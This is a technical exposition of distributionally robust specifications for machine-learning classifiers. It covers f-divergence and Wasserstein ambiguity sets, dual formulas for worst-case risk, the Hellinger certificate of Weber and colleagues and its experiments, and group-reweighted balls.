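# Distributionally robust specifications: guarantees over Wasserstein and f-divergence balls of distributions

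## What a specification over a ball of distributions says

A distributionally robust specification requires a system's average loss, or its chance of failure, to stay below a limit under every probability distribution of inputs within a stated distance of a reference distribution. These distributions form a ball, with the reference distribution at its centre and the stated distance as its radius. The reference distribution is usually the one behind the training or test data. Such a specification is useful because a failure rate measured on test data describes inputs like the test data, and the inputs in use may differ. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, give the example of a driving system trained on data from the northern hemisphere that then has to work in a desert.

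Such requirements belong to formal specification, in which engineers write down exactly what counts as correct behaviour before they try to prove that a system meets it. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) split a verification problem into a system, its environment and a specification. They count finding a suitable formal version of these among the biggest challenges in verifying neural networks. In slides on the subject, Seshia lists "distributional assumptions" and the associated guarantees as one class of specification for machine-learning components, alongside robustness, fairness and monotonicity. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still describes the gap between formal specifications and real distribution shifts as a crucial open challenge. A ball of distributions is one way to write down the environment,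 and it requires only a distance and a radius rather than a model of how the inputs will change.

### Three forms of claim

The examples use an image classifier $h$ that takes a photograph $x$ and returns a label. The correct label is $y$, and $z = (x, y)$ is the pair. A loss $\ell(z)$ measures how badly the classifier does on one photograph. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 when the classifier returns the correct label and 1 when it doesn't. If the pairs $z$ come from a distribution $P$, the expected loss $E_P[\ell(z)]$ is the average loss over $P$. For the 0-1 loss, this is the failure probability $p$.

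A *pointwise specification* covers every input in a region $R$:

$$\text{for all } x \in R: \quad h(x) = y.$$

The region might contain every image whose pixels each differ by at most 0.01 from those of a given photograph of a stop sign, where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). *SpecRepair* (2021) uses the general version, in which the network's output must lie in a given set for every input in another given set. These specifications do not involve probability, and a counterexample is a single image. Dreossi and colleagues require it to be an admissible input, to lie close enough to the original, and to change the classifier's behaviour by the required amount.

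A *single-distribution specification* limits the failure probability under one fixed distribution:

$$P(h(x) \neq y) \leq t.$$

A single misclassified photograph does not refute this claim. With $t = 0.05$, the claim is false only if the failure probability $p$ exceeds 0.05. Developers know $P$ only through samples, so in practice they refute the claim statistically. If the classifier fails on 80 of 1,000 fresh photographs, that is more than four standard deviations above the 50 failures expected at $p = 0.05$, which is strong evidence against the claim.

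A *distributionally robust specification* puts the same limit on a whole set of distributions:

$$\text{for all } Q \text{ with } D(Q, P) \leq r: \quad Q(h(x) \neq y) \leq t.$$

$D$ is a distance between distributions and $r$ is the radius. The set of permitted $Q$ is the ambiguity set. Weber and colleagues write their guarantee for a fixed classifier in this form, with a general bounded loss in place of the failure probability. Equivalently, the worst-case risk, which is the largest expected loss over the ambiguity set, is at most $t$. A certificate is a computed upper bound on the worst-case risk, with a proof that the bound holds, possibly with a stated confidence.

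A counterexample to the distributionally robust claim is a distribution that lies inside the ball and has a failure probability above $t$. Suppose the classifier fails on 2% of photographs under $P$, and $t = 0.03$. Let $Q$ draw each misclassified photograph twice as often as $P$ does, and the rest slightly less often. The failure probability is then $q = 0.04$, so $Q$ is a counterexample if its distance from $P$ is at most $r$, even though $P$ could have produced every photograph that $Q$ does. A single failure, however severe, does not refute the claim unless some distribution in the ball gives failures of that kind enough weight.

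The meaning of the specification depends heavily on the order of its quantifiers. An adversary picks the image in the pointwise claim but only $Q$ in the distributionally robust claim, where the image is then drawn at random from $Q$. The classifier $h$ and the limit $t$ are fixed before the adversary chooses, so the same $h$ must work for every $Q$. The reversed claim, "for every $Q$ there is a classifier with failure probability at most $t$", is far weaker because it allows a new classifier to be trained for each distribution.

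When the certificate comes from a random sample, it should guarantee that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the sample, the limit holds for all $Q$ in the ball at once. Weber and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. A guarantee that holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ for each $Q$ separately would be weaker, because the samples for which the bound fails could differ from one $Q$ to another, and nobody knows in advance which $Q$ will occur in deployment.

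The size of the ambiguity set determines where the claim falls between average-case and worst-case. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that the claim reduces to the ordinary average when the set contains only the true distribution, and to the pure worst case when it contains all distributions on a region.

### Divergences: how far one distribution reweights another

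Everything now depends on $D$. The f-divergences compare how often the two distributions produce the same input. Write $L(z) = dQ/dP(z)$ for the likelihood ratio, so that $L(z) = 2$ means that $z$ is twice as common under $Q$ as under $P$. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, the divergence is

$$D_f(Q \Vert P) = E_P[f(L(z))].$$

If $Q = P$, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0. The centre $P$ is always the second argument. The order matters because swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes most of these divergences. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) use the same order in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* and point out that this loses no generality, since swapping the arguments gives another f-divergence with a different $f$.

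The formula needs an extra term when $Q$ produces inputs that $P$ never does, because the likelihood ratio is infinite there. In the general definition, this term is the probability $Q$ assigns to those inputs multiplied by the rate at which $f$ grows for very large ratios. That rate is infinite for the Kullback-Leibler (KL) and chi-square divergences and one half for total variation and squared Hellinger. Some work on total variation still excludes new inputs from the ball, but the balls here include them whenever the distance stays finite.

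| Divergence | $f(s)$ | If $Q$ has inputs that $P$ never produces | Value when failures double from 2% to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, $KL(Q \Vert P)$ | $s \log s - s + 1$ | infinite | 0.008 |
| Chi-square | $(s - 1)^2$ | infinite | 0.020 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac{1}{2}\lvert s - 1 \rvert$ | finite, at most 1 | 0.020 |
| Squared Hellinger, $H^2$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}(\sqrt{s} - 1)^2$ | finite, at most 1 | 0.0018 |

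KL is also the average of $\log L$ under $Q$, with natural logarithms. Total variation is half the L1 distance between the two distributions, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Failure of the classifier is an event, so a total variation distance of 0.02 allows the failure probability to rise by at most 0.02. The Hellinger distance $H$ is the square root of the last entry's divergence. The factor of one half, which Weber and colleagues also use, keeps $H$ between 0 and 1, and $H$ equals 1 exactly when the two distributions have no inputs in common.

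The last column is the counterexample from above. The same $Q$ lies at 0.008, 0.020 or, for $H$ itself, 0.042, depending on the distance. A radius therefore means little unless we know which distance it uses, and a larger radius in one distance does not necessarily give a stronger guarantee than a smaller radius in another.

### Wasserstein distances: what it costs to move the inputs

A Wasserstein distance starts from a transport cost $c(z, z')$, the price of turning input $z'$ into input $z$, with $c(z, z) = 0$. A coupling of $Q$ and $P$ is a joint distribution of pairs whose first member follows $Q$ and whose second follows $P$. Kuhn and colleagues describe the two distributions as piles of sand and a coupling as a plan for reshaping one pile into the other, which specifies how much sand goes from each origin to each destination. The transport distance is the average cost under the cheapest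 plan:

$$\inf_{\text{couplings}} E[c(Z, Z')].$$

Let $d$ be an ordinary distance between inputs. With $c = d$, the result is $W_1$, the least average distance moved. $W_2$ is the square root of the least average squared distance. $W_\infty$ is the smallest possible value of the largest single move, ignoring moves of probability zero. Since $W_1 \le W_2 \le W_\infty$, the $W_\infty$ ball is the smallest of the three at a given radius. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses the average cost without taking a root, so with a squared Euclidean cost its radius is the square of a $W_2$ radius.

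Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) stress in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* that a $W_1$ ball limits how far points move on average, but not how far any single point moves. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel value, no two images are more than 1 apart. A $W_1$ radius of 0.01 then permits changing every image by 0.01 or replacing one image in a hundred with any other image.

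The cost function also determines which changes are allowed. Kumar and colleagues, like Sinha and colleagues, often set the cost of changing a label to infinity, so that only the photographs can change. In this report, the Wasserstein distance is always between two distributions from which images come, but *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) measures it between two single images, treating pixel brightness as the mass to be moved.

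A Wasserstein ball around $P$ contains distributions with inputs that $P$ never produces, because transport can move probability to new places. Sinha and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer it to f-divergences, which they consider effective when the set of possible inputs is fixed. But the two families overlap. Total variation is an f-divergence and also the transport distance for a cost of 1 whenever $z \neq z'$, however far apart the two inputs are.

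It also matters here whether the ball is centred on the true population or on the finite sample that developers hold. If the population has a density, each single point has probability zero, so a KL ball around the sample never contains the population, whatever its radius, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) observe in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*. The Hellinger distance has a similar problem, because every continuous distribution lies at the maximum distance, 1, from any finite sample. Weber and colleagues therefore centre the ball on the population and use the sample only to estimate the mean and variance of the loss. A Wasserstein ball around the sample contains continuous distributions, so it can include the population if its radius is large enough.

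### Two shifts compared

Two shifts in the photographs show how differently the distances behave. The brightening shift makes every pixel of every photograph brighter by 0.01 and leaves the labels unchanged. Suppose that every original photograph has a black border and no pixel above 0.99. The new-source shift draws 95% of photographs from $P$ and 5% from a camera that never contributed to the data. Suppose that this camera's images could not have come from $P$ but have the same mix of labels. Using the largest pixel change as the distance between images gives the following values.

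| Distance from $P$ | Brightening by 0.01 | 5% from a new source |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 0.05 |
| $KL(Q \Vert P)$ | infinite | infinite |
| Hellinger, $H$ | 1 | 0.16 |
| $W_1$ | 0.01 | at most 0.05 |
| $W_2$ | 0.01 | at most 0.22 |
| $W_\infty$ | 0.01 | up to 1 |

Most people would not notice the brightening shift, yet total variation takes its largest possible value, because the event "the border is exactly black" has probability 1 before the shift and 0 after it. No f-divergence takes into account how close the new images are to the old ones. $W_1$ does, and it equals 0.01 here. One transport plan moves every photograph by exactly 0.01, and no plan can have a smaller average distance because the average image moves by that amount.

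The comparison reverses when 5% of the photographs come from the new source. Total variation is then at most 0.05, however strange the new photographs are, because the other 95% of the distribution is unchanged. This is close to the contamination model of robust statistics, in which a fixed fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary source; Kuhn and colleagues connect that model to total variation balls. KL can be infinite, as it is here, and then no KL ball of finite radius contains the shifted distribution. $W_1$ is at most 0.05 times the diameter of the input space, because 95% of the photographs can stay in place and the rest move at most one diameter. This bound relies on the assumption about labels. If the new source had a larger share of stop signs than $P$, and the distance between different labels were infinite, $W_1$ would be infinite. $W_\infty$ depends only on the longest move,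 however few photographs move that far.

Kumar and colleagues argue that divergences are unsuitable for out-of-distribution shifts, because KL becomes infinite and total variation reaches 1 when the two distributions share no inputs. This is right for the brightening shift but seems too strong in general, since total variation is small and useful when only a minority of the inputs is new.

Their paper also shows how freely the transport cost can be chosen. A CIFAR-10 image, from a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values, so brightening all of them by 0.01 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 0.55, and a visible colour shift moves it much further. Kumar and colleagues instead measure a colour or brightness change by the smallest setting of the transformation that turns one image into the other, and treat the distance as infinite if no setting does. This makes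 a large colour shift a modest move, but it puts two photographs of different scenes infinitely far apart, so a ball built on this cost would exclude the new-source shift at every radius.

### Where the idea comes from, and certifying as opposed to training

The mathematics grew out of inventory planning. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied a newsvendor who must decide how much to order while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. He chose the order that maximises expected profit under the worst demand distribution with that mean and variance. Rahimian and Mehrotra call him "arguably the first" to take this approach, and credit Delage and Ye with the name distributionally robust optimisation. Very different distributions can share the same moments, such as mean and variance, so a set defined by moments includes implausible distributions that plentiful data would rule out. Ben-Tal and colleagues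 therefore turned in 2013 to divergence balls around a reference distribution. In a 2018 journal paper, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that for many losses the worst case over a Wasserstein ball can be found by solving a finite convex program, where earlier methods had relied on slow global optimisation. Machine learning researchers have used both kinds of ball. Sinha and colleagues applied Wasserstein balls to deep networks, and Weber and colleagues later certified classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, over Hellinger balls.

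Most of this literature is about choosing something: an order quantity, a portfolio, the weights $\theta$ of a network. The problem has two layers,

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q:\, D(Q,P) \leq r} E_Q[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

The subject here is certifying an existing model, which involves only the inner layer, with $\theta$ fixed. This layer is a supremum over infinitely many distributions, but duality reduces it to a minimisation over one or two numbers. Any proved upper bound on the supremum is a valid certificate, even a loose one.

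*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks* (2024) trains small networks against the worst distribution in a ball around the training set, which is expected to reduce overfitting and make the networks more resistant to outliers and noise. Such training may well produce a better network, but a separate bound is needed to establish how the finished network performs over a given ball. Sinha and colleagues train with a penalty on transport instead of a prescribed radius, then compute an upper bound on the trained network's worst-case loss for any radius.

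A certificate can also apply to a network that was trained without using a ball of distributions. Weber and colleagues treat the classifier as a black box and need only its losses on a sample. Developers must settle on the classifier before they draw that sample. If they tune the classifier on the sample, the two are no longer independent, and the stated confidence no longer follows.

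## Divergence balls: reweighting the inputs

For any f-divergence ball, duality turns the worst-case risk into a minimisation over two numbers. The derivation is short and shows what information a certificate needs.

### Deriving the dual

Suppose for now that $Q$ produces no inputs that $P$ never does. The likelihood ratio $L(z)$ then describes $Q$ completely, and $E_Q[\ell] = E_P[L\ell]$. The worst-case risk is the solution of

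$$\max_{L \ge 0} \; E_P[L\ell] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_P[L] = 1, \quad E_P[f(L)] \le r.$$

The equality makes $Q$ a probability distribution, and the inequality keeps it inside the ball. Now put a price $\lambda > 0$ on the divergence and a price $\eta$ on the total probability. For every permitted $L$, the unused divergence $r - E_P[f(L)]$ is at least zero and $1 - E_P[L]$ is exactly zero. Adding priced multiples of them therefore cannot lower the objective:

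$$E_P[L\ell] \le E_P[L\ell] + \lambda\big(r - E_P[f(L)]\big) + \eta\big(1 - E_P[L]\big) = \lambda r + \eta + E_P\big[L(\ell - \eta) - \lambda f(L)\big].$$

Inside the last expectation, the value of $L$ at one input has no effect on the term for any other input. So each term is at most the largest value that any number $s \ge 0$ could give it in place of $L(z)$. The convex conjugate $f^*(t) = \sup_{s \ge 0}\{st - f(s)\}$ expresses that largest value as $\lambda f^*((\ell - \eta)/\lambda)$. Every $\lambda > 0$ and every $\eta$ therefore give a valid upper bound on the worst-case risk, and the dual is the smallest of these bounds:

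$$\min_{\lambda,\, \eta} \; \lambda r + \eta + \lambda E_P\left[f^*\left(\frac{\ell - \eta}{\lambda}\right)\right].$$

Kuhn and colleagues prove that the minimum equals the worst-case risk if $r > 0$, $f$ is continuous at 1 and the expected loss under $P$ is not $-\infty$. KL, chi-square, total variation and squared Hellinger all have a continuous $f$. The inequality alone is enough for certification, so a developer can stop the minimisation early.

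For KL, $f^*(t) = e^t - 1$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\eta$ to zero gives $\eta = \lambda \log E_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$, and only one number remains:

$$\min_{\lambda > 0} \; \lambda r + \lambda \log E_P\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right].$$

The worst distribution in the KL ball multiplies the weight of each input by a factor proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, so inputs with higher losses become more common. The chi-square dual has a simpler solution, $E_P[\ell] + \sqrt{r \operatorname{Var}_P(\ell)}$, when the radius is small enough that no input's weight would turn negative. Other divergences usually need a numerical search for $\eta$. In *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization*, Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2026) numerically approximate a constant of the same kind in a related problem, because no explicit formula is known for many choices of $f$.

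These formulas also show when a certificate is impossible. If the loss has such heavy tails that $E_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$ is infinite for every $\lambda$, the worst-case risk over any KL ball of positive radius is infinite. For a chi-square ball, the worst-case risk is finite as long as the loss has finite variance under $P$.

The dual uses $P$ only to average a function of the loss, so we can estimate the dual from a list of the model's losses on a sample from $P$ and treat the model as a black box. Such a list is not enough for a Wasserstein certificate, which depends on how the loss changes between neighbouring inputs. But a divergence certificate ignores which inputs cause the losses, so two classifiers with the same list of losses receive the same certificate, even if one fails on random photographs and the other on every photograph taken in fog.

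### Failure probabilities: a problem in two numbers

With a 0-1 loss the list contains only zeros and ones, and the failure probability $p$ summarises it completely. Suppose an adversary wants to raise the failure probability to $q$ with as little divergence as possible. The cheapest way is to multiply the weight of every failing input by $q/p$ and the weight of every correctly handled input by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. Because $f$ is convex, uneven weights within either group would only increase the divergence. The worst-case failure probability is thus the largest $q$ that satisfies

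$$p\, f\left(\frac{q}{p}\right) + (1-p)\, f\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right) \le r.$$

The table gives the solutions for a radius of 0.1 and three values of $p$. The values for $p = 0$ come from the general definition of the divergences, which allows for inputs that $P$ never produces. The last column gives the smallest radius at which each ball contains a shift from 1% failures to 11%.

| Distance | Equation for $q$ | $p = 1\%$ | $p = 0.01\%$ | $p = 0$ | Radius for 1% to 11% |
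|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $q = p + r$ | 11% | 10% | 10% | 0.10 |
| KL | $q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} = r$ | 8.1% | 2.3% | 0 | 0.17 |
| Hellinger, $H$ | $\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)} = 1 - r^2$ | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.17 |
| Chi-square | $q = p + \sqrt{r\,p(1-p)}$ | 4.1% | 0.33% | 0 | 1.01 |

The KL dual gives the same answer as the equation. At $p = 1\%$ the minimum is at $\lambda \approx 0.463$, where $e^{1/\lambda} \approx 8.67$. The two terms are $\lambda r \approx 0.046$ and $\lambda \log(0.99 + 0.01 \times 8.67) \approx 0.034$, which add up to about 0.08.

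A radius of 0.1 means something different for each divergence, so the column for $p = 1\%$ does not show that total variation gives the most cautious guarantee and chi-square the least. A shift from 1% to 11% measures 0.10 in total variation and 1.01 in chi-square, so a chi-square ball of radius 0.1 allows a much smaller shift in this direction. Even the choice between $H$ and its square matters, since a radius of 0.1 for $H^2$ would give $q = 27\%$ at $p = 1\%$.

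The radii also can't be converted from one divergence to the other at a fixed rate. KL gives a clearly larger $q$ than Hellinger at $p = 1\%$, the two values are equal at about $p = 0.01\%$, and Hellinger gives the larger value as $p$ approaches zero. A fairer comparison would fix a specific shift, compute its distance in each divergence, and use those distances as the radii.

The relative increase is also greatest for the most reliable systems, because making a rare event many times more common changes the distribution as a whole very little. Under a KL ball of radius 0.1, a failure probability of one in a hundred rises about eightfold, while one in ten thousand rises about 230-fold, to about one in 44. Halving the failure probability of an already reliable system should therefore reduce the certified value by much less than half.

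### Inputs that the centre never produces

The divergences differ most clearly in the column for $p = 0$. If the classifier never fails on inputs from $P$, reweighting those inputs cannot make it fail. A KL or chi-square ball contains only reweightings, since any new input would make the divergence infinite, so $q = 0$ at every finite radius. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 also contains distributions that move 10% of the probability from $P$ to new inputs. If the classifier fails on those inputs, $q$ is 10% for the total variation ball and about 2% for a Hellinger ball of the same radius.

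Kuhn and colleagues distinguish two versions of the ambiguity set. The unrestricted set contains every distribution within the radius. The restricted set, which much of the literature uses, also requires $Q$ to give probability zero to every event that has probability zero under $P$. The two sets coincide for KL and chi-square but differ for total variation and Hellinger, where a certificate for the restricted set does not cover new inputs.

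In the dual, the difference amounts to one constraint. Write $f_\infty$ for the rate at which $f$ grows at large ratios, which is one half for total variation and squared Hellinger. The unrestricted dual requires

$$\eta + \lambda f_\infty \ge \sup_z \ell(z),$$

where the supremum runs over all possible inputs. The restricted dual needs $\eta + \lambda f_\infty$ to reach only the largest loss that occurs under $P$.

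Total variation with $p = 0$ shows the effect. Its conjugate is $f^*(t) = \max(t, -\tfrac{1}{2})$ for $t \le \tfrac{1}{2}$. The loss is 0 on the support of $P$, so choosing $\eta = \lambda/2$ reduces the objective to $\lambda r + \lambda/2 - \lambda/2 = \lambda r$. If some input outside the support has a loss of 1, the unrestricted constraint becomes $\lambda \ge 1$, so the minimum is $r$. The restricted constraint is only $\lambda \ge 0$, which gives a minimum of 0.

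The unrestricted certificate therefore needs an upper bound on the loss over all inputs, in addition to the list of losses. The 0-1 loss is always at most 1. An unbounded loss, such as cross-entropy, has an infinite worst case over the unrestricted total variation or Hellinger ball, even if every loss under $P$ is small.

Work by Daunas and colleagues supports the view that the definition of the set matters here at least as much as the choice of $f$. Their result is only an analogy, because they study distributions over models and minimise risk where a certificate maximises it. They consider only distributions that give no weight outside the support of a reference distribution, and prove that the solution has exactly the reference's support for every strictly convex, differentiable $f$ for which a suitable normalising constant exists. Their framework includes Hellinger, so replacing KL with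 Hellinger does not help with new inputs unless the set also admits them. Swapping the arguments of KL does admit them. For example, a ball of radius 0.1 in $KL(P \Vert Q)$ allows $q = 9.5\%$ at $p = 0$.

None of this applies when $p$ is small but not zero. Zero failures on 1,000 test photographs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to about 0.3%. At $p = 0.3\%$, the KL ball of radius 0.1 gives $q \approx 5.2\%$. A developer who put the observed failure rate of zero into the formula would report $q = 0$ instead.

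### A Hellinger certificate for large networks

In 2022, Weber and colleagues made the most ambitious use of a divergence ball for certifying networks among the works discussed here. They bounded the worst-case risk over a Hellinger ball centred on the true population, using only the mean and variance of the loss. Their bound applies to any loss between 0 and a known maximum $M$.

Their proof represents each distribution by the square root of its density, written $\psi_P$ and $\psi_Q$. Densities integrate to 1, so these are vectors of length 1, and their inner product is $1 - H^2(P, Q)$. Expected values are inner products too, since $E_P[g] = \langle \psi_P, g\psi_P \rangle$ for any bounded function $g$.

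The next step takes $g = M - \ell$ and forms the Gram matrix of the vectors $\psi_Q$, $\psi_P$ and $g\psi_P$, which is the 3-by-3 table of their inner products. A Gram matrix never has a negative determinant. The mean and variance of the loss under $P$, together with the Hellinger distance, fix every entry except $\langle \psi_Q, g\psi_P \rangle$. The determinant is a quadratic function of that entry, and requiring it to be non-negative confines the entry to an interval. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then converts the lower end of the interval into a lower bound on $E_Q[g]$, which is the same thing as an upper bound on $E_Q[\ell]$. With $\mu$ and $V$ for the mean and variance of the loss under $P$, the result is

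$$\sup_{H(P,Q) \le r} E_Q[\ell] \le \mu + 2(1 - r^2)\sqrt{r^2(2 - r^2)\,V} + r^2(2 - r^2)\left[M - \mu - \frac{V}{M - \mu}\right].$$

The formula holds for radii up to a limit that depends on $\mu$, $V$ and $M$. For the 0-1 loss, the limit is the radius at which the bound reaches 1.

The bound grows with the variance and shrinks to the ordinary expected loss as the radius goes to zero. It applies to a single given model, so it avoids complexity measures such as VC-dimension, which appear in bounds covering a whole class of models. For the 0-1 loss, the variance is $p(1-p)$ and the bound equals the Hellinger values in the table. If we write $p = \sin^2 a$ and $1 - r^2 = \cos b$, the bound becomes $\sin^2(a + b)$, so moving to the edge of the ball rotates the vector by the fixed angle $b$. For losses that take more than two values, the bound can exceed the exact dual because the mean and variance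 don't fully describe the loss distribution.

Developers have only a sample, so Weber and colleagues replace the mean and the standard deviation with upper bounds. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the mean, and an inequality by Maurer and Pontil bounds the standard deviation. Each bound fails with probability at most $\delta/2$, so both hold together with probability at least $1 - \delta$. All the experiments use $\delta = 0.01$.

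Estimating the error rate $p$ from a sample can raise the bound considerably. If a classifier fails on 1% of 10,000 test photographs, substituting the two upper bounds into the formula at a radius of 0.1 gives 8.2%, against 5.7% if $p$ were known to be 1%. For the 0-1 loss, an exact binomial bound on $p$ would lower this to about 6.3%. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that other inequalities do better when the variance is low, and leave them to future work. When reimplementing the method, it is safer to substitute the two bounds directly, because the combined formula as printed seems to lack the margin on the leading mean term. At radius zero it returns the sample mean, which cannot be a 99% upper bound.

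### What the experiments establish

Weber and colleagues compute certificates for EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on ImageNet's thousand classes, and for the language model BERT on 2,000 Yelp reviews. They also cover CIFAR-10 and SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Their losses include the 0-1 loss and a bounded loss based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two-class tasks, they also give a lower bound on the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. They describe the ImageNet certificates as the first non-vacuous ones for generalisation to new domains.

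This was an advance in scale, since the earlier Wasserstein methods in the paper's comparison were applied to nothing larger than MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. But a bound is non-vacuous if it is below 100%, which is a weak requirement. For a classifier with 15% error under $P$, the certified error is 26% at a Hellinger radius of 0.1 and passes 50% at about 0.27, before any allowance for sampling. The bound stays below 100% up to a radius of about 0.78, though few developers would find it useful at radii that large.

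The label-shift experiment tests the certificates against shifts whose size is known exactly. A label shift changes how often each class occurs but leaves the distribution of inputs within each class unchanged, so $H$ equals the Hellinger distance between the two lists of class frequencies. Weber and colleagues generate 100,000 random class distributions on the CIFAR-10 and Yelp data by thinning out classes, removing them and adding unseen ones. Every observed error rate falls within the certified bounds, but there is a clear gap between the observed rates and the bounds. Weber and colleagues attribute this gap to random sampling, which can miss the worst label distribution, and to the Hellinger ball, which also contains all other kinds of shift within the same radius.

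The second reason can account for most of the gap. Suppose a classifier has a 5% error rate over ten equally common classes, and one class is absent in deployment. The Hellinger distance between the two distributions is 0.23, and the certificate at that radius bounds the error rate at 27%. Dropping one class can raise the error rate to at most 5.6%, which happens if the classifier made no errors on that class. The certificate is correct, but most of the 27% comes from guarding against distributions that a label shift cannot produce.

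On coloured MNIST the certificates are quite tight. The digits 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red in the training set, and the test set reverses the colours. A classifier trained to sort the digits into these two groups learns to rely on colour, so it is right on the training distribution and fails on the reversed one. Weber and colleagues mix the two distributions, with a share $\gamma$ from the training distribution. The two sets of images do not overlap, so $H = \sqrt{1 - \sqrt{\gamma}}$.

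The bound is tight here because the experiment is constructed to come close to the worst distribution in the ball. If the classifier is always right on the original colours and always wrong on the reversed ones, its error rate on the mixture is $1 - \gamma$. Putting $p = 0$ and this $H$ into the bound also gives $1 - \gamma$, so only the sampling margin and any imperfection in the classifier separate the curves. The experiment confirms that the bound cannot be much smaller in general, but it provides little evidence of how tight the bound is for shifts not designed to defeat the classifier.

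Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger bound with Wasserstein certificates on an artificial task, because the Wasserstein methods cannot handle ImageNet-sized models. The inputs come from two round Gaussian clouds in the plane, centred at $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, and the shift moves every point by the same vector $v$. For this shift the $W_2$ distance is $\lVert v \rVert$ and the Hellinger distance is $\sqrt{1 - e^{-\lVert v \rVert^2/8}}$, so each length of $v$ fixes a radius for both kinds of ball. The bound by Sinha and colleagues quickly becomes vacuous as the shift grows. A bound by Cranko and colleagues, which uses the model's Lipschitz constant (a limit on how fast its output can change), also loosens as the networks become wider or deeper. The Hellinger bound hardly depends on the architecture.

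The finding about architecture probably carries over to other tasks, but the finding about tightness may not, because this setting suits the Hellinger distance. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so after a shift of length 1 the old and new distributions still overlap heavily, with $H = 0.34$. For the brightening shift, $H$ is 1 and the Hellinger certificate gives no useful guarantee.

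To use any of these certificates, a developer must still supply a radius. If the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed, $H$ depends only on the inputs, so unlabelled deployment data would in principle be enough to estimate it. Weber and colleagues concede that estimating the Hellinger distance from data is difficult in practice and "remains largely an open problem". Their method therefore gives the worst-case risk at each radius, but does not determine which radius applies to a particular deployment.

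Two other papers pursue certificates of this kind in different settings, and both still require choosing a radius. *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (2022) aims to certify performance on a whole unseen distribution rather than on individual inputs. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) covers federated learning, where many clients hold separate datasets. It gives f-divergence bounds on the whole distribution of risk by extending a standard inequality for the gap between an observed and a true cumulative distribution. The paper describes these bounds as asymptotically minimax optimal, meaning that an adversary can match them exactly in the limit of many large datasets.

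### The ball ranks classifiers by their ordinary error

When the loss is 0-1, $q$ depends only on $p$ and $r$, so a certificate over a divergence ball restates the ordinary error rate on a different scale. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) shows that, over the restricted ball with the same radius for every classifier, a classifier whose worst-case error is below 1 has a smaller worst-case error than another exactly when it has a smaller ordinary error. For training, this means that the classifier with the smallest $p$ also has the smallest $q$. A developer who uses the worst-case 0-1 error to compare classifiers or tune settings would make the same choices using the ordinary error.

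This means the certificate cannot distinguish a fragile classifier from a sturdy one with the same error rate. The certificate is still correct, because $q$ is an upper bound for every distribution in the ball.

In practice developers train with a smoother surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy, because the 0-1 loss is hard to optimise. Hu and colleagues prove two further results for this case, under different conditions. In the stronger result, training against the ball has a solution that makes the same predictions as the Bayes optimal classifier for $P$, which has the lowest possible error on the training distribution. This result requires a differentiable $f$, a model class that contains every measurable function, knowledge of the true $P$, and a surrogate from a family that includes the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses. Hu and colleagues call these assumptions strong, and no finite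 network trained on a finite sample meets them.

The other result covers finite samples and networks with a single real-valued output. Every stationary point of training against the ball is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a "steeper" loss, which gives high-loss examples more influence. With a limited model class, the resulting classifier can differ from the one ordinary training produces with the original loss. But the steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled photographs, and robustness in the surrogate loss does not guarantee robustness in the error rate. The objection is weaker for regression, where developers often care about the same loss in training and in use.

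Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the freedom of the adversary, who can give every single input its own weight and so simply picks out the failures. Their remedy is to let the adversary reweight only whole groups that the developer specifies, such as classes or places of collection, while the distribution within each group stays fixed. For a chi-square ball of modest radius, the worst-case risk becomes

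$$R + \sqrt{r}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_g P(g)\,(R_g - R)^2},$$

where $R$ is the overall risk and $R_g$ is the risk within group $g$. The second term is large when the classifier does much worse on some groups than on others.

Reweighting only whole groups of inputs can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose 5% of photographs under $P$ show night scenes. Classifier A fails on 20% of these and on no daytime photographs, so its overall failure probability is 1%. Classifier B fails on 2% of photographs, day or night. With a chi-square radius of 0.1, the worst-case failure probability over the ordinary ball is 4.1% for A and 6.4% for B. If only the share of night scenes can change, the worst case is 2.4% for A and 2.0% for B. An engineer who expects more night driving should prefer B, but only the grouped version of the specification ranks B ahead of A.

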